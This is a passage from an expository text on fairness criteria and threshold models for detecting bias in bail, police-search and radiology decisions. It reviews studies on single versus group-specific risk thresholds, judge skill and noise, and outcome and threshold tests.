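*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, a standard it calls equal opportunity. Applied to bail, this amounts to predictive equality, since it requires equal release rates among defendants who would behave well. A lender can meet the standard by choosing a cut-off for each group on an existing credit score. A stricter standard in the same paper, equalized odds, also requires that people who would default have an equal chance of a loan whatever their group.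 There may be no pair of fixed cut-offs that satisfies both conditions, so the lender may have to decide some cases by lottery, which the rule of Valera and colleagues does not allow.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) generalizes these results with one family of group thresholds that covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. A single number controls how far apart the thresholds are. When there are several sensitive features, such as race and gender, one threshold per group is not always enough. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives a correction for each individual from the probabilities that the person belongs to each group.

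Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downsides of these policies in Broward County, Florida, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants that the news organization ProPublica collected. Each simulated rule jailed 30 percent of defendants. With a single threshold, 39 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants went to jail. The next table compares the constrained rules with the single threshold. "Low risk" means the single threshold would have released the person.

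| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Predictive equality | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10 percent | 4 percent |

Parity rules and biased judges can both set different thresholds for different groups, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its existence. Equalizing detention rates in Broward County would require a higher threshold for black defendants, but Adams gives them a lower one. A parity rule therefore could not excuse Adams's thresholds in a county like that, though it might in a place where white defendants posed more risk.

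### The case for one threshold

The simplest argument for a single threshold is that two people who pose the same risk should receive the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue from welfare. Victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so jailing a dangerous man mostly benefits his own community, which is also harmed by his absence. If these harms and benefits are about the same for everyone, setting the threshold at *c* is best for each community as well as for society as a whole. Raising the threshold for one group would then keep some of its members out of jail, but the loss of safety for its other members would outweigh the group's gain.

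A single threshold also has a legal advantage. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to government decisions.

Many demands for different thresholds start from unequal false positive rates. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10, had labelled 44.9 percent of black defendants who were not re-arrested as higher risk, against 23.5 percent of white defendants. But a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both races. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues that the gap in error rates is no sign of unfairness. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a class, each with 30 papers. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse.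 Whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20 percent chance that the paper deserved an A. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrong, and 20 in section 2, 4 of them wrong. So 10 percent of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40 percent in section 2.

Long thinks a wronged student in section 2 would not have been better off in section 1, because the teacher would have read the paper in the same way. Equalizing the rates would mean raising grades in one section or lowering them in the other, for reasons unrelated to the papers. Requiring equal rates can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. If the state gave money to people at high risk of re-arrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black people, so some black people would get nothing while white people with the same risk got paid.

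This seems right about the individual student's complaint, but Hardt and colleagues have a different reason for equalizing error rates, which the example does not address. When a lender cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones in some group, the good borrowers normally suffer for it. Requiring equal opportunity shifts the loss to the lender, who then has a reason to collect better information. A court probably would not respond in the same way, since a judge does not profit from better forecasts.

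A single threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, if someone can manipulate the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend 20 percent of the time, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is 30 percent or higher. He sorts black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all the average risk of 20 percent. Every score is accurate on average for the people who receive it, and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet no white defendant is detained. The model of Valera and colleagues rules this out by assuming that every judge uses the true risk given *x* and *z*.

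### The case for different thresholds

The welfare argument for a single threshold depends on detention doing the same harm in every group. But Aziz Huq, a law professor who co-wrote the cost-of-fairness paper with Corbett-Davies, argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that jailing a black defendant harms other people more than jailing a white defendant does. One in four black children has a parent who goes to prison or jail at some point. Huq cites research that links a parent's incarceration to a 49 percent rise in infant mortality among black families, with no similar rise among white families. Heavy use of jail also reinforces the belief that black people are criminals, which affects even those who have never met a police officer.

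Huq expects both these harms and the benefits of preventing crime to fall mainly on the defendant's own racial group, because American neighbourhoods remain segregated and most crime occurs within racial groups. If the harms are greater for black defendants and the benefits are the same, the break-even risk is higher for black defendants.

If the cost differs by group, *c* becomes *c*(*z*), and the best threshold for each group equals the cost for that group. Suppose the cost is 0.40 for white defendants and 0.50 for black defendants. A judge who applies 0.40 to everyone now loses 0.005 per black defendant by being too harsh. Adams, with a threshold of 0.30 for black defendants, loses 0.02, four times the earlier figure.

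Huq argues for two thresholds only for less serious offences, where the wider harm from detention may be as large as its benefit. For murder, sexual assault or armed robbery, the harm to victims is so large that the wider harm from detention hardly matters, and a single threshold is enough. By that reasoning, the case for two thresholds would be stronger in a court that detains people to stop them missing court dates than in one that detains them to prevent killings.

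Huq rejects the objection that jail costs white defendants more, who on average earn more and so lose more pay. This kind of argument could justify Adams, because it would support a higher threshold for white defendants. His reasons are partly that it uses existing inequality to discount harm to black people, and partly that poorer families have less to fall back on when someone goes to jail. He also considers black politicians and police chiefs who once supported harsh drug enforcement in their own communities to protect the people there. He says a lower threshold for black suspects would have been justified if they had been right about the benefits, but he thinks the evidence has shown that they were wrong.

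The objection that race is a crude measure of these costs is harder to answer. If the main harm is to children, a court could set a higher threshold for parents of any race. Huq accepts that a jurisdiction might use economic disadvantage instead of race in some cases. This measure would not capture the stigma that falls on black people generally, but it would probably be easier to defend in court. He expects explicit racial thresholds to be in "serious constitutional jeopardy" and blames the legal doctrine for this.

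Long accepts that unequal harms can justify or even require different thresholds, and Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Huq for the same possibility. The dispute is mostly about how much the harms differ and whether the state may use race to respond to them. Huq admits that governments have collected very little data on the wider harms of detention, so nobody yet knows whether *c*(*z*) differs between groups by one point or by twenty.

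### When the recorded outcome is biased

Anyone who applies the model to real courts has to estimate risk from records of reoffending, which are usually records of arrest. Suppose police arrest patterns inflate the recorded risk of black defendants by a quarter, so that a true risk of 0.32 appears as 0.40. A judge who applies a threshold of 0.40 to the recorded risk of both groups is holding black defendants to a threshold of 0.32 on true risk. To apply 0.40 to everyone's true risk, the judge would need a threshold of 0.50 on recorded risk for black defendants, which would look like favouritism to anyone who trusted the records.

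In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use this problem to dispute the claim that fairness reduces safety. They reanalysed the Broward County data with methods meant to isolate the causal effect of race. They found racial bias in the data, and more of it in the forecasts of common statistical models trained on those data. They argue that if forecasts are biased in this way, a fairness constraint may correct an error instead of reducing accuracy, and the extra crime attributed to the constraint may partly reflect how police make arrests.

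This is a serious objection to estimates that use arrests for minor offences, but it is weaker against the Broward County estimates in the table, which concern violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research showing that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences roughly matches what victims report. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. That makes it hard for anyone, including them, to show that a constrained forecast is closer to the truth. The problem is smaller when the outcome is a missed court date, because the court records it without relying on an arrest.

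### What two thresholds per judge cannot represent

Under the rule, the chance of detention jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a judge always makes the same decision about two people from the same group who have the same risk. But Kleinberg and colleagues found a lot of noise in the decisions of New York judges. If a judge releases one white defendant with a risk of 0.45 and detains another with a risk of 0.35, no single threshold for white defendants fits both decisions. Either the judge misjudged a risk, which the model rules out, or the threshold changed between the two cases. To fit such a judge, an analyst would have to let the chance of detention rise gradually with risk, or let the threshold vary at random from case to case.

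A threshold may also vary for reasons other than chance. Three members of the New York team and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein report in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to prior records. The judges rank too many felony defendants near the top of their implicit list for detention and too many misdemeanour defendants near the bottom. Measured against true risk, this amounts to a lower threshold for felony defendants, but *θ*(*v*, *z*) does not include the charge.

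Leaving out the charge can create the appearance of racial bias. Suppose a judge detains felony defendants when their risk is at least 0.30 and misdemeanour defendants when it is at least 0.50, whatever their race. If 70 percent of black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants face felony charges, the judge's average threshold is 0.36 for black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants. An analyst who allowed only one threshold per group would report a gap of about eight percentage points, though the judge never considered race. The judge's mistake about charges still affects black defendants more, but the remedy would be better information about risk rather than a change of attitude towards them. An analyst can separate the effect of charges from racial bias by estimating a threshold for each combination of judge, group and charge, much as Corbett-Davies and colleagues do with prior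 convictions, but each estimate then uses fewer cases.

Valera and colleagues also keep each judge's thresholds fixed over time. A judge who becomes stricter after a released defendant commits a notorious crime would need new thresholds. If the judge heard more cases with black defendants after the change than before, pooling the two periods could again produce a gap between groups that existed in neither period.

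## The assumption that all judges predict equally well

Valera and colleagues assume that every judge uses the true risk, so all judges have "the same prediction ability". They think dropping this assumption would be interesting but difficult, and they leave it to later research.

The assumption combines four claims: judges have the same information about a defendant, their estimates are correct, they apply those estimates without noise, and they predict equally well for both groups. Each claim can fail while others hold. For example, a judge who knows little about a defendant can still make correct estimates, in the sense that 30 percent of the people he gives a 30 percent risk fail to appear. Some failures only shift a judge's apparent threshold, and the model still correctly describes whom he jails, but others create a gap between groups that differences in thresholds don't cause.

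### Mistakes that work like a different threshold

Suppose a judge misreads the risk of group *z* in a consistent way, so that a true risk of *r* looks to him like *g*(*r*). Suppose also that *g* is strictly increasing, which means that he always ranks a riskier member of the group above a safer one. He detains people whose apparent risk is at least *c*:

*g*(*r*) ≥ *c*

Because *g* is strictly increasing, it has an inverse, and the rule is the same as

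*r* ≥ *g*⁻¹(*c*)

The judge acts exactly as if he knew everyone's true risk and used a threshold of *g*⁻¹(*c*). The table gives this threshold for three kinds of mistake, each with a cutoff *c* of 0.40.

| How the judge misreads the group | Apparent risk | Threshold on true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates every risk by a quarter | 1.25*r* | 0.32 |
| Adds ten points to every risk | *r* + 0.10 | 0.30 |
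| Halves every distance from an average of 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.5*r* | 0.60 |

We cannot tell from court records whether a judge holds the false belief in the first row or dislikes the group and uses a threshold of 0.32. The same problem arose in the earlier example of a judge who wrongly added ten points to everyone's risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) count both the false belief and the dislike as racial bias, and distinguish them from accurate statistical discrimination.

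The judge in the third row underestimates how much people differ in risk. He has the same cutoff as the others, but he looks very lenient because he thinks no one is much more dangerous than average.

Beliefs and preferences can also cancel each other out. Suppose a judge overstates black defendants' risk by a quarter but, out of sympathy, requires an apparent risk of 0.50 before jailing them. His threshold for them is then 0.40 in true risk. If his threshold for white defendants is also 0.40, he treats equally risky people equally, and an analyst would find no gap between the two thresholds.

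A threshold on true risk can describe how a judge treats people without identifying the cause. If the threshold is 0.32, a black defendant with a risk of 0.35 goes to jail whether the judge holds a false belief or is hostile. However, such a threshold no longer describes the judge's decisions if the judge mis-ranks people within the group, for example by giving too much weight to the current charge, as New York judges did.

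### Unequal information about two groups

Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 10 percent chance of failing to appear and half have a 50 percent chance. The judge uses a cutoff of 40 percent for everyone. In group A he can tell the two kinds of people apart, so he detains the higher-risk half. In group B he cannot, perhaps because the files contain little information, so he assigns everyone the correct average risk of 30 percent and detains nobody.

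The judge has the same cutoff for both groups and no false beliefs about either, but he releases people from group B whose true risk is 50 percent. An analyst who assumes that the judge knows everyone's true risk will conclude that his threshold for group B is above 50 percent and that he favours the group.

If the cutoff were 25 percent instead, the judge would jail all of group B, including the half whose risk is only 10 percent, and the same analyst would conclude that the judge is hostile to that group.

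| Judge's actual cutoff | Detained in group A | Detained in group B | Inferred threshold for A | Inferred threshold for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | Half | Nobody | Between 10 and 50 percent | Above 50 percent |
| 25 percent | Half | Everyone | Between 10 and 50 percent | 10 percent or lower |

Poor information pulls every estimate towards the group's average, so it looks like leniency when that average is below the cutoff and like severity when it is above. No function *g* can represent this, because *g* must have an inverse, and a function that turns both 10 and 50 percent into 30 percent has none. The official in the earlier example created this kind of ignorance on purpose by ignoring white defendants' records.

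The model still holds if the analyst sees only what the judge sees, because 30 percent is then the correct estimate for a member of group B. But analysts usually estimate risk with a statistical model and a large database, and they may be able to distinguish between people in group B whom the judge could not tell apart. The inferred threshold then depends on the analyst's information as well as the judge's.

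Group B may be harmed even where the apparent gap in thresholds does not exist. With a cutoff of 25 percent, half of group B is in jail at a risk for which the judge would release anyone in group A.

### Noise can look like bias

A judge may also have the right information but use it inconsistently, which adds noise to their risk estimates. This noise differs from missing information because the judge takes each risk estimate at face value instead of moving it towards the average.

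Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each contain 60 people with a 10 percent risk of failing to appear, 30 with a 35 percent risk and 10 with a 60 percent risk. In both groups, the judge jails anyone whose risk he estimates to be above 40 percent. His estimates for group A are exact, so he jails 10 people and releases 90, of whom 18.3 percent fail to appear. His estimates for group B are ten points too high or ten points too low, equally often. He therefore estimates half of the people at 35 percent to be at 45 percent, and jails these 15 along with the 10 at 60 percent. He releases the other 75, of whom 15 percent fail to appear.

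The judge jails more people from group B, and those he releases from that group behave better than those he releases from group A. This suggests that he holds group B to a lower threshold, although he uses 40 percent for both groups. The noise does little harm as measured by the cost formula, because the 15 extra detainees are only five points below the cutoff, but it still produces a false finding of bias.

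Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, model a decision maker who selects everyone whose true value plus an error exceeds a threshold. In bail decisions, selection means release, and a defendant's value is the chance that he will appear in court. They prove that larger errors never reduce the total loss from wrong decisions, where each mistake counts in proportion to how far the person's true value is from the threshold. But they also work out when larger errors can raise the average value of the people selected, which can happen because the errors remove many who only just qualified.

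Whether extra noise raises or lowers the average value of the people selected depends on the selection rate. If values and errors are independent and normally distributed, slightly more noise raises the average when the selection rate is above about 80 percent and lowers it below that. New York City judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, so on these assumptions extra noise about one group would make its released members riskier, as if judges were favouring the group. In a court that releases 90 percent, the same noise would make judges seem hostile to the group. Real bail risks aren't normally distributed, so 80 percent is only a rough guide for courts.

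Lu and Smits mainly study who benefits from a treatment, and their paper contains no court data. But their warning that a gap in outcomes may come from "differences in underlying gains, decision noise, or thresholds" also applies to courts. They also prove that if a decision maker must select a fixed share of people, more noise can never improve the group selected. Comparing decision makers at the same selection rate therefore gives a much clearer measure of who predicts well.

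### Judges whose decisions fit no threshold

Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York judges mis-rank defendants, but they compared groups of judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a way to test one judge at a time. The test relies on the fact that a judge who estimates risk correctly and applies a single threshold to black defendants releases only those below it and jails the rest. So no category of black defendants he releases can be riskier, on average, than a category he jails. This holds whatever extra information the judge picks up in the courtroom.

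Rambachan proves that the test needs two assumptions. Some characteristics must affect only the judge's estimate of risk and not his threshold, since otherwise a separate threshold for every kind of defendant could explain any decision. There must also be a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been. Otherwise one could always suppose that the judge had perfect foresight and jailed exactly those who would have fled.

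Quasi-random assignment limits how many jailed defendants could have failed to appear if released. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 black defendants in a low-risk category, and 5 of them fail to appear. Even if the 5 in jail would all have failed too, the total would be at most 10 in 100. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 of 100, of whom 3 fail, so at most 7 of the 20 he jailed, or 35 percent, would have failed. If 45 percent of the high-risk black defendants he released failed to appear, he could have had fewer failures by jailing some of them and releasing the same number of the low-risk defendants he jailed. No risk threshold for black defendants can then explain his choices.

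Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, ran the test on the data that Kleinberg and colleagues used. They kept only black and white defendants and the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000 cases and together heard 243,118. They predicted risk with an algorithm trained on defendants whom other judges had released, then sorted defendants into ten levels by that prediction. The table gives the share of judges who failed. The last column corrects for the chance that some of the 25 judges would fail by luck alone.

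| What the judge's threshold may depend on | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 percent | 24 percent |
| Race | 48 percent | 24 percent |
| Race and age (over 25 or not) | 48 percent | 20 percent |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56 percent | 32 percent |

The row for race is close to a direct test of the model in which each judge has one threshold per group. Six of the 25 judges fail it, and just as many fail when the threshold has to be the same for both races. Group-dependent thresholds therefore do nothing to explain the mis-ranking in this sample. (The higher figures for felony charges are odd, because a more flexible threshold should fit more judges, not fewer. The researchers regrouped defendants for each version of the test, so the rows are not strictly comparable.)

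To gauge the size of the mistakes, the researchers looked at the 12 judges who failed before the correction when thresholds could depend on race and age. They would have to set aside about 31 percent of the median judge's cases before some set of thresholds could fit the rest. These judges underreacted to risk. Their decisions implied beliefs that varied too little between the safest and the most dangerous defendants, as if a judge saw risks of 20 and 40 percent where the true risks were 10 and 50 percent.

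All the largest violations involved people in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. When the researchers tested only the middle six tenths, every judge passed. A threshold may well describe decisions about defendants with mid-range risk, but mistakes are harder to detect there because the people compared differ less in risk.

"At least 20 percent" is a low estimate because the test resolves uncertainty about private information and about the people in jail in the judge's favour. A judge who passes may therefore still predict badly. The test also cannot detect a stereotype that preserves the ranking of the defendants it applies to. A judge who overstates every black defendant's risk by a quarter still jails the riskiest black defendants first, so he passes. Rambachan shows that when beliefs may be wrong, the data can identify only a threshold that mixes preferences with mistaken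 beliefs, of which *g*⁻¹(*c*) is a simple case. He can measure whether a judge exaggerates or understates the difference between two kinds of black defendant, but an error that inflates the odds equally for all of them cancels out in the comparison.

The result could also overstate the judges' mistakes if some unrecorded feature changes their thresholds. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. If married defendants were more likely to miss court and judges were also more reluctant to jail them, a judge could fail the test while predicting perfectly. The share of judges who fail also depends on what they were trying to prevent. When the researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as the outcome, at least 64 percent of judges failed. When they allowed judges to give separate weights to missed court dates, violent crimes and other crimes, at least 20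 percent failed, as before. All the cases date from before New York's 2019 bail reform.

### Some judges predict better than others

If judges shared correct risk estimates and each used one threshold, judges with the same release rate would release equally risky people. More lenient judges would see more misconduct because they would also release riskier people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found neither pattern in 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

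Before deciding, these judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They often ignored the recommendation, as they were allowed to, releasing 54 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained and jailing 12 percent of those it would have released.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 17 percent of those released miss court or face a new arrest. If that rate would have been 14 percent had the judge released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores, the judge's ranking is worse than the algorithm's. The three-point difference cannot come from leniency, because both release the same number of people.

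Some people with low scores were in jail, so the researchers used quasi-random assignment to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. For each cutoff on the risk score, the researchers plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants.

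They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' rankings raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Defendants released by judges with high release rates had no more misconduct than those released by other judges. They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than someone releasing defendants at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all.

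The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were noisy, but those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so the differences were mostly not luck. Experience, race, gender and political party did not predict which judges predicted well, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

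The good and bad judges used the recorded information in much the same way, overriding the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used other information. The good judges outperformed a statistical model of their own decisions, while the bad judges, like the average New York judge, did worse than such a model. Bad judges were also more likely to start jailing low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

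Group-dependent thresholds can make a judge look unskilled, because a judge who jails one group at a lower risk will not release the safest people overall. But the effect is small. If every level of risk is equally common, as in the earlier example, and the two groups are the same size, a judge with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.30 has a failure rate of 17.9 percent among released defendants. A single threshold of 0.35 releases the same number of people with a failure rate of 17.5 percent, so the ten-point gap in thresholds adds less than half a point to the failure rate. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they looked at racial groups separately, and a racial gap in thresholds would not produce those results within a single group.

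These judges had already seen the risk scores, so the study measures what they added to the algorithm rather than how well they would predict alone. It also assumes that judges cared only about misconduct. The law in this city required them to, and the findings barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests as misconduct.

### Poor skill can change the threshold itself

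So far we have treated skill and thresholds as separate, but a decision maker who knows that he predicts poorly may adjust his threshold. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied this among radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The burdensome action is a diagnosis, which leads to antibiotics. The data cover 5.5 million X-rays from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where patients are assigned to radiologists more or less at random.

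Outcomes are missing here too, because doctors often can't tell whether a patient had pneumonia once he has taken antibiotics. The researchers could observe only missed cases, which they defined as patients who left without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent.

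Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If all radiologists ranked patients in the same way, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. The finding alone rules out equal skill, because a radiologist who diagnoses more patients and misses more cases than a colleague with similar patients must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which radiologists can differ in skill and in how bad they consider each kind of error. They estimate that the average radiologist considers a missed case 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. That implies treating anyone whose chance of pneumonia is at least 1 in 7.7, or 13 percent. The cutoff varies little, from about 15 percent at the 10th percentile of the error ratio to about 11 percent at the 90th.

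Two radiologists might both use a 13 percent risk threshold and each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The better one can narrow the likely cases down to 120 people, of whom 90 are ill, and the worse one only to 300, of whom 80 are ill. The risk on both lists is well above 13 percent, so each radiologist treats everyone on their list. The worse one treats two and a half times as many people and misses 20 cases instead of 10.

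Someone who assumed equal skill would attribute the extra 180 diagnoses to a lower threshold. The less skilled radiologist does diagnose pneumonia from weaker signs on the X-ray, which Chan and colleagues call a lower diagnostic threshold, but not at a lower risk that the patient has it. Requiring both radiologists to diagnose the same number of patients could make things worse, because the less skilled one would have to send home people with a substantial chance of pneumonia.

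Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78 percent of the variation in outcomes. Those shares depend on the form of their model, but the finding that radiologists who diagnose more patients also miss more cases does not. They did not compare groups of patients. But if a radiologist found one group's X-rays harder to read, then by the same reasoning he would diagnose more patients in that group, even if he weighed missed cases against false alarms in the same way for everyone. This would look like bias.

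### Whether judges read one group better than the other

The claim that judges read both groups equally well matters most for measuring bias, and the evidence on it is the thinnest. Ash and Marangon (2024), in *Judging Disparities*, built a model around it. Each judge sees a noisy signal of a defendant's risk, and the signal is more precise when judge and defendant are of the same race. For defendants of another race, it becomes more precise as such defendants make up more of the judge's caseload. Experience also helps. The judge's estimate is

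*μ* / (1 + *ρ*) + *ρs* / (1 + *ρ*)

where *μ* is the average risk in the defendant's group, *s* is the signal and *ρ* is its precision. When *ρ* is 3, the judge gives three-quarters of the weight to the signal. When *ρ* is one-third, he gives three-quarters of the weight to the group's average. Suppose the average is 30 percent and a defendant looks like a 50 percent risk. The judge with the precise signal estimates 45 percent, and the other estimates 35 percent. With a cutoff of 40 percent for both, only the first will jail him. Judges should therefore be harsher on dangerous members of their own race and more lenient on safe ones.

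Ash and Marangon studied roughly 900,000 criminal cases against black and white defendants in Wisconsin between 2005 and 2017. They used a machine-learning forecast of reoffending within two years as the measure of risk, and checked if black judges' decisions about whether to incarcerate at sentencing followed this forecast especially closely when the defendant was black.

Among judges for whom black defendants made up less than half of the caseload, a rise of one standard deviation in the score increased a black defendant's chance of incarceration by 4.4 percentage points more when the judge was black than when the judge was white. This figure adjusts for the same difference among white defendants. In the full sample, the extra effect was only 1.1 points, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They acknowledge that this goes against their prediction. More experienced judges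 followed the score more closely, as the model predicts, but the difference was well under one point.

They also estimate that the decisions of white judges with few black defendants followed the score more closely for black defendants than for white ones, by about 2 points per standard deviation. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because one would expect the opposite if white judges had trouble assessing black defendants. How closely decisions follow a score also depends on how many defendants are near the cutoff, and Wisconsin judges must consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as future crime. The study makes unequal information plausible for some judges but doesn't establish it.

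The New York evidence also hints that judges may find it harder to separate safe from dangerous defendants when the defendants are black. Rambachan and Ludwig found that the largest violation involved black defendants for 75 percent of failing judges when thresholds could depend on race and age, and for 93 percent when thresholds could depend on race and felony charges. But they measured each violation relative to its margin of error, so a violation of a given size counts as larger in a group with more cases.

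In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller differences in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. When surveyed about setting money bail, the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. Some of what looks like a lower threshold for black defendants in such a court may therefore be the result of poor prediction that affects them most.

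## Inferring thresholds from how decisions turn out

Police officers and judges do not write down the risk at which they would search a car or jail a defendant, so researchers have to infer an officer's threshold from whom the officer searched and what the searches found. Much of this research uses police stops, because a search shows within minutes whether the officer's suspicion was right. Risk here is the probability that a person is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon. The burdensome action is the search, so a lower threshold is again more severe. Outcomes are missing for people who were not searched, whereas in bail decisions they are missing for people who were jailed.

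### Becker's outcome test

The simplest way to look for bias is a benchmark test, which compares how often officers search drivers of different races. As with detention rates, search rates can differ without bias if one group carries contraband more often. Adjusting for recorded differences rarely solves the problem, because officers also react to nervousness or evasive answers, which are hard to record.

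Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of decisions instead, which researchers now call an outcome test. For example, he argued that a bank that holds everyone to one standard should find that its minority borrowers repay as often as its white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably accepted only exceptionally good minority applicants. For police searches, researchers compare hit rates, the share of searches that turn up contraband. A lower hit rate for black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker evidence.

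Becker's argument works for a marginal driver, whose risk is at the threshold, but a hit rate is an average over everyone the officers searched. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose white pedestrians have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying a weapon, and officers can easily tell which. For black pedestrians, the chances are 1 and 50 percent. Officers search everyone whose risk is at least 10 percent, whatever their race. Their hit rate is 75 percent for white pedestrians and 50 percent for black pedestrians, so an outcome test would indicate bias against black pedestrians when there is none.

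The outcome test can also get the direction of a real bias wrong. Officers who searched white pedestrians at a risk of 5 percent and black pedestrians only at 40 percent would have these same hit rates. The test would then indicate bias against black pedestrians, the group the officers favoured. The cause is infra-marginality, which also made the behaviour of released defendants a poor guide to a judge's thresholds.

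In 2001, Knowles, Persico and Todd proposed an economic model in which the problem disappears. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) summarizes it. Drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the chance of getting caught, and officers weigh the value of finding it against the cost of a search. If one kind of driver carried contraband 75 percent of the time, officers would search such drivers constantly, and many of them would stop carrying it. Drivers and officers keep adjusting until every kind of driver the officers search carries contraband at the same rate, which equals the officers' threshold. The average risk of the searched drivers then equals the marginal risk, so Becker's test works.

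Engel and Tillyer objected that this requires drivers and officers to be rational, and drivers to know exactly how likely a search is. Drivers whom the police rarely stop seem unlikely to know that. Anwar and Fang in 2006 instead compared officers of different races. If no officers are prejudiced, the ranking of driver groups by search rate or hit rate should not depend on the officer's race. But this method cannot detect a bias that officers of all races share.

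### How the threshold test works

Simoiu and colleagues estimate the threshold itself. Their threshold test uses the same kind of rule as Valera and colleagues' model, but *v* is a police department instead of a judge. Each department has a threshold *θ*(*v*, *z*) for drivers of each race *z*. The search rate is the share of drivers in a group whose risk is at or above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average risk of those drivers.

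We could find the threshold from these two rates if we knew the general shape of the risk distribution. Suppose risk in some group is spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum *m*. Officers search 20 percent of the drivers and find contraband on 36 percent of those they search. They are searching the riskiest fifth, so the threshold is 0.8*m* and the average risk of the drivers they search is 0.9*m*. That average is 0.36, so *m* is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.32.

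But the same two rates would also fit a group in which 80 percent of drivers have a risk of 2 percent and the rest have a risk of 36 percent. The threshold could then be anything above 2 percent and up to 36 percent.

Simoiu and colleagues give two hypothetical cases that would produce identical records. In both, officers search 71 percent of "red" drivers with a hit rate of 39 percent, and 64 percent of "blue" drivers with a hit rate of 44 percent. A benchmark test and an outcome test would both indicate bias against red drivers.

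| | Threshold for red drivers | Threshold for blue drivers | Group with the more severe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar spread of risk in both groups | 30 percent | 35 percent | Red |
| Blue drivers' risks much more spread out | 30 percent | 25 percent | Blue |

In the bottom row, officers can tell guilty and innocent blue drivers apart more easily. That raises the hit rate for blue drivers and spares many low-risk blue drivers a search, so both tests get the direction of the bias wrong.

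The threshold test therefore needs assumptions about how risk is distributed. It models each stop in three steps:

1. The officer sees the driver's risk. The model draws this risk from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with one number for the group's average risk and another for how closely drivers cluster around it.
2. The officer searches the driver if the risk is at least *θ*(*v*, *z*).
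3. If the officer searches, he finds contraband with a probability equal to the driver's risk.

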